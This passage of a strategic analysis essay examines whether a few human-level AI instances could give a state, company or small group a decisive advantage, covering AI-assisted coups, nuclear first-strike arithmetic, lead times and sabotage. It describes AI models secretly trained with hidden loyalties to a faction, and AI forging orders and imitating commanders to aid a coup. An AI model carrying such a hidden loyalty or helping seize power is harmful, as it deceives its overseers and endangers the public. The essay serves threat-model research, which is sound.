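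Plotters might need to replace only the few hundred soldiers who have to act at the critical moment. Even then, small models in armed robots might be more useful than human-level instances. The plotters would have to acquire the robots without raising suspicion, which would be easiest if the state had already bought them for its own forces.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a few people, such as the leaders of an AI company or a government, could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. Ten instances might be enough for this. Scarcity would even help the plotters, because anyone who controlled the only ten instances would have exclusive access. But the instances would have to be much better than the cheap systems that a parliament, a court or loyal officers could use to look for signs of a plot.

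A small group might also get the state to deploy AI on its behalf. Davidson and his co-authors describe a government installing AI systems in its armed forces or agencies after someone has secretly trained them to serve a particular person or group. The plotters would have to corrupt only one model. The hidden loyalty would not be dangerous until the model was deployed on a mass scale, but the government would do that and pay for the chips and robots. Inspectors who found the problem in one copy could remove it from all the others, if they found it before the coup.

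A coup doesn't always require enough force to defeat the rest of the army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers usually want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters can therefore succeed by making everyone believe they have already won, which is why they often capture broadcasting stations first. A few AI instances might help by forging orders, imitating commanders' voices and answering each doubtful officer. This approach can still fail, as it did in the Soviet Union in 1991, when the plotters controlled state television but its evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank.

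Coups are probably the strongest case that a few instances could have an enormous political effect. But a coup gives the plotters only the power that the state already had, and other great powers would keep their armies and nuclear weapons. The plotters would gain a decisive strategic advantage only if their country already had one or was about to get one.

### Directing forces that already exist

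A government already commands soldiers, ships and drones, so a few AI instances could have a large effect by improving its orders. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by the Washington research organisation CSIS, recommends replacing large American military staffs with smaller ones that use AI. CSIS expects AI to cut decision times from days to minutes.

Ten instances could not direct everything in a large war. Four million drones a year is about 11,000 a day. If ten instances worked at human speed around the clock, they would have 79 seconds for each drone, while a pilot might need ten minutes or more to fly one to its target. The instances could still choose which part of the front to attack and leave the flying to pilots or small models. They would matter a great deal in that role, but they would rely on many people and other systems.

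Lanchester's model gives a rough estimate of the value of better direction. If a few instances made every unit in a force twice as effective, the force could match an enemy 41% larger whose units were as good as its own had been before. To match an enemy three times as large, its units would have to become nine times as effective, which is about the limit the RAND researchers suggest for a quality advantage.

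A commander can also improve the odds by attacking an enemy one part at a time. A force of 100 would lose to 140 equally good units in one battle. If it fought them as two separate groups of 70, it would beat both and have about 14 units left. This is the best argument that a few planners could gain an advantage by directing existing forces, because it doesn't require better weapons or more troops. But to beat an enemy three times as large this way, the force would have to split the enemy into more than nine equal groups and fight each one separately, and a competent enemy would notice and bring its forces together.

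Planners also need to know what is happening. ScienceBlog reports that RAND researchers considered whether one brilliant AI general might direct a whole war from headquarters. They concluded that senior commanders should still set goals and let local units decide how to achieve them, because the main limit is information, not thinking power. Soldiers at the front know things that headquarters doesn't, and smarter planners cannot make up for reports that never arrive. CSIS says that China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. Ten instances in a single data centre would be an obvious target for such attacks.

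A few instances also can't direct weapons that their owner doesn't have. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that, after an AI-driven industrial explosion, robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. That many interceptors might weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent, while better orders to existing forces could not. A few instances might design the factories, but their owner would still have to build them and mass-produce the interceptors.

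## Could rivals keep a temporary advantage from becoming decisive?

A state that gets ahead by using a few AI instances has to turn its lead into domination before its rivals catch up. Meanwhile, rivals can sabotage the instances or prepare their own defences. A rival with nuclear weapons could also destroy the leading state's cities in response to an attack.

### Nuclear retaliation

A state with second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, so nobody can threaten its survival without risking their own. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore argue that AI would have to undermine nuclear retaliation before it could give anyone a decisive military advantage. They note that the United States might win an all-out war with China, but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

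Great superiority in other areas does not remove this limit. In a March 2026 discussion of AI and nuclear deterrence with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American and South Korean economies are together about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have little power to force concessions from it on issues it cares about. He thinks a contest between nuclear powers depends less on which is stronger than on which will accept a greater risk of nuclear war.

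Lalwani listed three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival launches.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a rival has 100 warheads and an attack destroys each with a probability of 0.95. If the results are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is:

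0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.006

If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 warheads, it would destroy all of them only 0.6% of the time, and five would survive on average. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

In practice, several warheads often share one target. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200, and an attacker that sank it would destroy them all. The table shows how the chance of complete success depends on how many targets the rival divides its 100 warheads among.

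| Separate targets | Chance of destroying all, at 95% per target | At 99% per target | At 99.9% per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |

A country that kept all its warheads on five submarines would be much more vulnerable to a new way of finding submarines than a country that spread them among 100 lorries. The largest nuclear powers use several delivery systems. The United States has bombers and missiles in silos and on submarines, and Russia and China also have missiles on lorries. If a few AI instances invented an excellent submarine sensor, their owner would still have to find the lorries and destroy the silos within the same few minutes.

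Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds. If interceptors stopped four out of five surviving warheads, each of the original 100 would have a 1% chance of getting through, and there would be a 37% chance that none did. But interceptors are expensive, and the rival can launch decoys alongside real warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI instances could write better software for telling warheads from decoys, though the rival would try to hide the data needed to test it.

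Strategists disagree about whether an attacker has to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Most academics who study the subject think that if even 10% of Russian or Chinese weapons got through, the damage would be so terrible that destroying the other 90% would matter little. The US government has long held a different view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A state that could destroy 95% of a rival's arsenal might make more credible threats and win some concessions. That would be a large advantage, but to dominate the rival, the state would have to convince the rival's leaders that it was willing to lose several cities.

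### Attacking the command network

An attacker has a much better chance if a single attack can stop every warhead at once. If the attacker has a 50% chance of disabling the network that carries launch orders, and nobody can fire without orders, the chance of preventing all retaliation rises from 0.6% to just over 50%.

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems. AI might help an attacker blind a rival's early-warning system or interrupt its orders. Cyber operations would also suit an owner with few instances, because they would not require sensors across the oceans or thousands of interceptors.

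However, he and Lalwani doubt that such an attack would work. The American command system consists of more than 150 smaller systems, and nuclear powers keep backup networks that use different frequencies and software, or no digital technology at all. An attacker with a 50% chance of disabling each of three independent networks would have only a 12.5% chance of disabling all three. The attacker would probably also need to stay inside the networks undetected for a long time, and a rival that detected the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. For the same reason, the attacker could not test its program on the real networks, and a replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the rival's most secret systems.

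Cutting off a rival's leaders from their nuclear forces would not necessarily prevent retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may tell the commander to fire back. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had Perimeter, a system for launching a retaliatory strike automatically if the country's leaders were dead. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might delay a rival's response while the attacker looked for the rival's weapons. The attacker would still need to find and destroy nearly all of them.

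### Why deterrence might still fail

Leopold Aschenbrenner is much more confident that AI could overcome these obstacles. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that those who have it will wield "complete dominance" over those without it. But he is writing about AI far beyond human level, and his suggestion of thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile depends on robot factories. On his view, a few human-level instances would matter mainly as a step towards that kind of AI and industry.

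Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains in more detail how a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible by changing the relative costs of missiles and interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the cost advantage. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would shift to the side building interceptors.

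That example requires a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts only that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would leave the interceptor costing the same as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult on his own figures. At two American rocket companies, production accounts for 31% to 51% of spending, and research and administration account for most of the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of about two to three. To reach ten, AI would also have to eliminate about 70% to 80% of production costs. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings in production too. A star tracker, which is used to determine which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

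Pimpale's attacker also needs large numbers of radar satellites and underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The scenario supports the strategic importance of AI but only weakly supports the importance of a few instances, because the attacker needs so much hardware and rivals would have years to watch the satellites go up.

A few instances might do more by analysing information that their owner already has. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals might not know if the United States suddenly became much better at this. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can use, and AI might find mobile missile launchers in them. China would see no new American satellites or sensors to warn it that its launchers were no longer safe.

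A president would still have to trust the AI's findings. Lalwani asks what would happen if advisers told the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. Nobody could test the claim without starting a nuclear war, and the system might have mistaken decoys for real launchers. Even if the system were right, the president might not dare to use the advantage it offered.

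### How long a lead has to be

In the past, a long enough technological lead could have made one country stronger than the rest of the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to estimate how long the lead would need to be in the age of advanced AI. A soft takeoff is a period of rapid but continuous progress. Kokotajlo started from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

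Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939, for example, would have beaten the combined forces of the world of 1910. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it would take between about four months and three years. A lead of that length might then be decisive, and he pointed out that leads of a year or so are common in technology. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that, in such a future, one AI project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

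The leading project could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it would not have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, because people and institutions would work much as they do now. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

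His historical comparison works less well after 1945. Even with thirty more years of progress in computers, aircraft and precision weapons, the United States of 2020 could not have conquered the world of 1990 without risking its own destruction, because that world had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the second car remains three seconds behind.

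Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten a year, so the project is three years ahead. If research then becomes ten times faster, the rival can discover 30 ideas in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the project would need 300 secret ideas. It could get them if it made most of its discoveries itself. But if 90% of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would speed up almost as much as it did. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind pushing two cars. The leading car's distance from the other grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

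The project in this example would still fall short if power depended on ideas rather than elapsed time. If domination takes 30 years' worth of ideas at the old rate of ten a year, the project needs 300 ideas, and it has only 30. One reader of the review suggested basing the model on ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that there was probably a better model along those lines.

Kokotajlo's review also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano doubted that a smaller organisation, such as a company, could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the US government if it could take control of the government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. He guessed that a company might gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start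 of a takeoff that lasted several years. Ten instances at human speed, which do the work of 42 people, would not bring a company near that share unless their work was extraordinarily good.

### From ten instances to a hundred

Instances may not stay scarce for long. In *The Price of Progress*, from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls. At the top of their range, it falls tenfold a year. The number of instances that an owner can run on the same budget after *t* years is then:

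10 × 10<sup>*t*</sup>

Ten instances become about 22 after four months and 100 after a year. An instance that costs Ord's illustrative $10,000 an hour would cost $100 an hour after two years and $1 after four.

An owner that could not get more chips would probably gain instances more slowly than prices fell, because cheaper hardware and competition between sellers also lower prices. If better software alone tripled the number of instances each year, ten would become 14 after four months and 30 after a year. The extra instances would strengthen the owner, but the same fall in cost would let poorer rivals afford their first ones.

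In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson put the best open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the leading models. If the first human-level instances had the same lead, their owner would have four months before rivals could run something similar. At the faster rate, in which ten instances become 22, the instances would do about 21 years of full-time human work in those four months, or 210 years if they thought ten times as fast as people. Symantec's estimate for the core team behind Stuxnet works out to two and a half to five years of work, so the instances could in principle write several programs of that kind. But they could not build a fleet or a missile shield in four months, however well they designed one.

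Benchmarks can understate how far rivals lag behind the leader. A developer can train a model on test-like questions, or on a leading model's answers, so that it scores well but handles unfamiliar work badly. An average score can also hide a much longer lag in one important skill, such as finding software flaws. If the leader uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, a rival that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. A rival may also need more computing power to match the leader's score. If each of its instances needed ten times as much, it could run only one on hardware that would run ten of the leader's.

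A leading company's closest rival may be another leading company rather than an open model, though. Within about a month of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had equalled the first version of that model on one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. A government worried about a foreign company's lead would care more about other leading companies' models than about open ones.

### Why the first to build it might not dominate

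Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. They define AGI as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans in every area of thought, a higher standard than matching a skilled professional. They imagine AI improving through a series of numbered levels. A country with level 30 might be able to dominate one with level 15, but not one with level 29. If each level took two months, a four-month lead would be only two levels, and a country would need to be two and a half years ahead to lead by 15.

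Several factors could make a long lead difficult to establish. Some researchers expect diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up to it. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. On a common scale of five security levels, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would protect them from a determined operation by a powerful state.

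A rival that stole the model would still need the chips to run it, which a small group might lack. But a major state with as many chips as the owner could also run ten instances, and the owner's lead would disappear as soon as that state got the stolen model working.

The most important objection is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That risk lowers the chance that the leader would dominate, but a leader who kept control might still do so. They acknowledge that none of their reasons is conclusive.

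### Sabotage

Rivals that cannot catch up may try to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, summarise it as preventive sabotage of any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. A rival would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. No state would make the bid if all of them expected this response.

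Game theory gives some support to the expectation that rivals would sabotage each other. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does.

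Katzke and Futerman think that the decision to race is different, because racing could lead to war or to AI that nobody controls. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. A state should hold back too if:

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even a little trust would be enough. But the result depends on the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but in their revised example a state that races alone does as well as it would if both held back, and a state that holds back alone gets nothing. With those payoffs, racing is never the worse choice. A state would have a reason to hold back only if its choice affected what the rival did, as they argue it would, or if sabotage or an agreement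 reduced the payoff from racing.

Threats of sabotage have other weaknesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving while states deterred one another from building the most advanced systems. Eventually a developer could build those systems without a huge data centre. Sabotage may also come too late, because wrecking a training run does not stop an owner who has already trained a model and is running ten copies.

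As AI companies improve their security, hacking and covert sabotage may stop working, which would leave only missiles. A rival might then attack the wrong place. Suppose the instances are in one of 20 data centres, and the rival's intelligence service has a 90% chance of flagging the right one and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others. On average it would flag 2.8 data centres, and each flagged data centre would have only about a one-in-three chance of being the right one. A rival that bombed one of these would probably start a war without stopping the instances.

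The danger depends partly on what leaders believe. Smith and colleagues also worked on a set of RAND exercises in which participants faced a scenario where China was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Participants who thought the first country to achieve AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Leaders who mistakenly believed that ten instances could give a rival a decisive advantage might therefore launch an attack that the instances' actual capabilities did not justify.

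### Riding it out

Rivals can also make themselves harder to defeat, instead of trying to stop the leader. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. Their strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

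Resilience has an important advantage over sabotage, because a state can strengthen its defences without knowing where a rival's instances are or what they are doing. Many of the most useful nuclear defences are also simple. A country can hide its missile lorries under netting, drive them faster or build decoys. If it has 20 lorries and makes four convincing decoys of each, an attacker that cannot tell them apart has to destroy 100 vehicles instead of 20. The defender can do this without AI as good as the attacker's.

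But these measures have drawbacks. Winter-Levy warns that faster missile lorries are more likely to have accidents, and that a government worried about its command network might let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons. Pimpale adds that a country that builds more missiles may lose the spending contest if AI keeps making its rival's weapons cheaper. Resilience also works best against threats that a country can foresee. A country can add backup networks in case of a cyberattack, but it might keep using a code for years without suspecting that an AI had broken it.

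Rivals need time to prepare, so a rapid advance could leave them exposed for a while. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. It was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted. A few AI instances might give their owner a similar temporary advantage, which the owner would have to recognise and use before rivals adapted.

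### Are a few instances easier to hide or disable?

A few instances can still need a lot of hardware. If each one needs 100,000 times the normal computing power, ten of them use the same computing power as a million ordinary instances. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be hard to keep secret, because rivals could monitor its electricity use, buildings, suppliers and researchers. A government that had to build a new data centre for its ten instances would have the same problem.

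A company that already served millions of customers could more easily hide its instances among ordinary use. A small group might also escape notice, because ten instances that each used 100 times the normal computing power would need only as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, which the group might be able to rent. Either would find secrecy harder once it began to act on what the instances produced.

Keeping all the instances at one site can make them easier to disable. Katzke and Futerman warn that strict security would probably concentrate an AI project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it. Suppose a rival has a 70% chance of disabling any one site. Its chance of stopping all ten instances is 70% if they share a site, but 3% if each has its own site and the attacks succeed or fail independently. The rival would still disable seven instances on average. But spreading them out makes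 theft easier. If each site has a 5% chance of letting a spy copy the model, the risk is 5% with one site and 40% with ten.

The effect of an attack also depends on why there were only a few instances. A group that owned just enough chips for ten instances could not replace the chips quickly. A large developer that had chosen to concentrate its computing power could load the model onto chips elsewhere if it had kept a copy, and might have it running again within hours.

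Destroying the instances would not destroy what they had already produced. If they had found a way to break a code and their owner had saved the method, an ordinary computer could still run it. To prevent this, a rival would have to attack before the instances had discovered anything important, when it would have the least evidence that they ever would.
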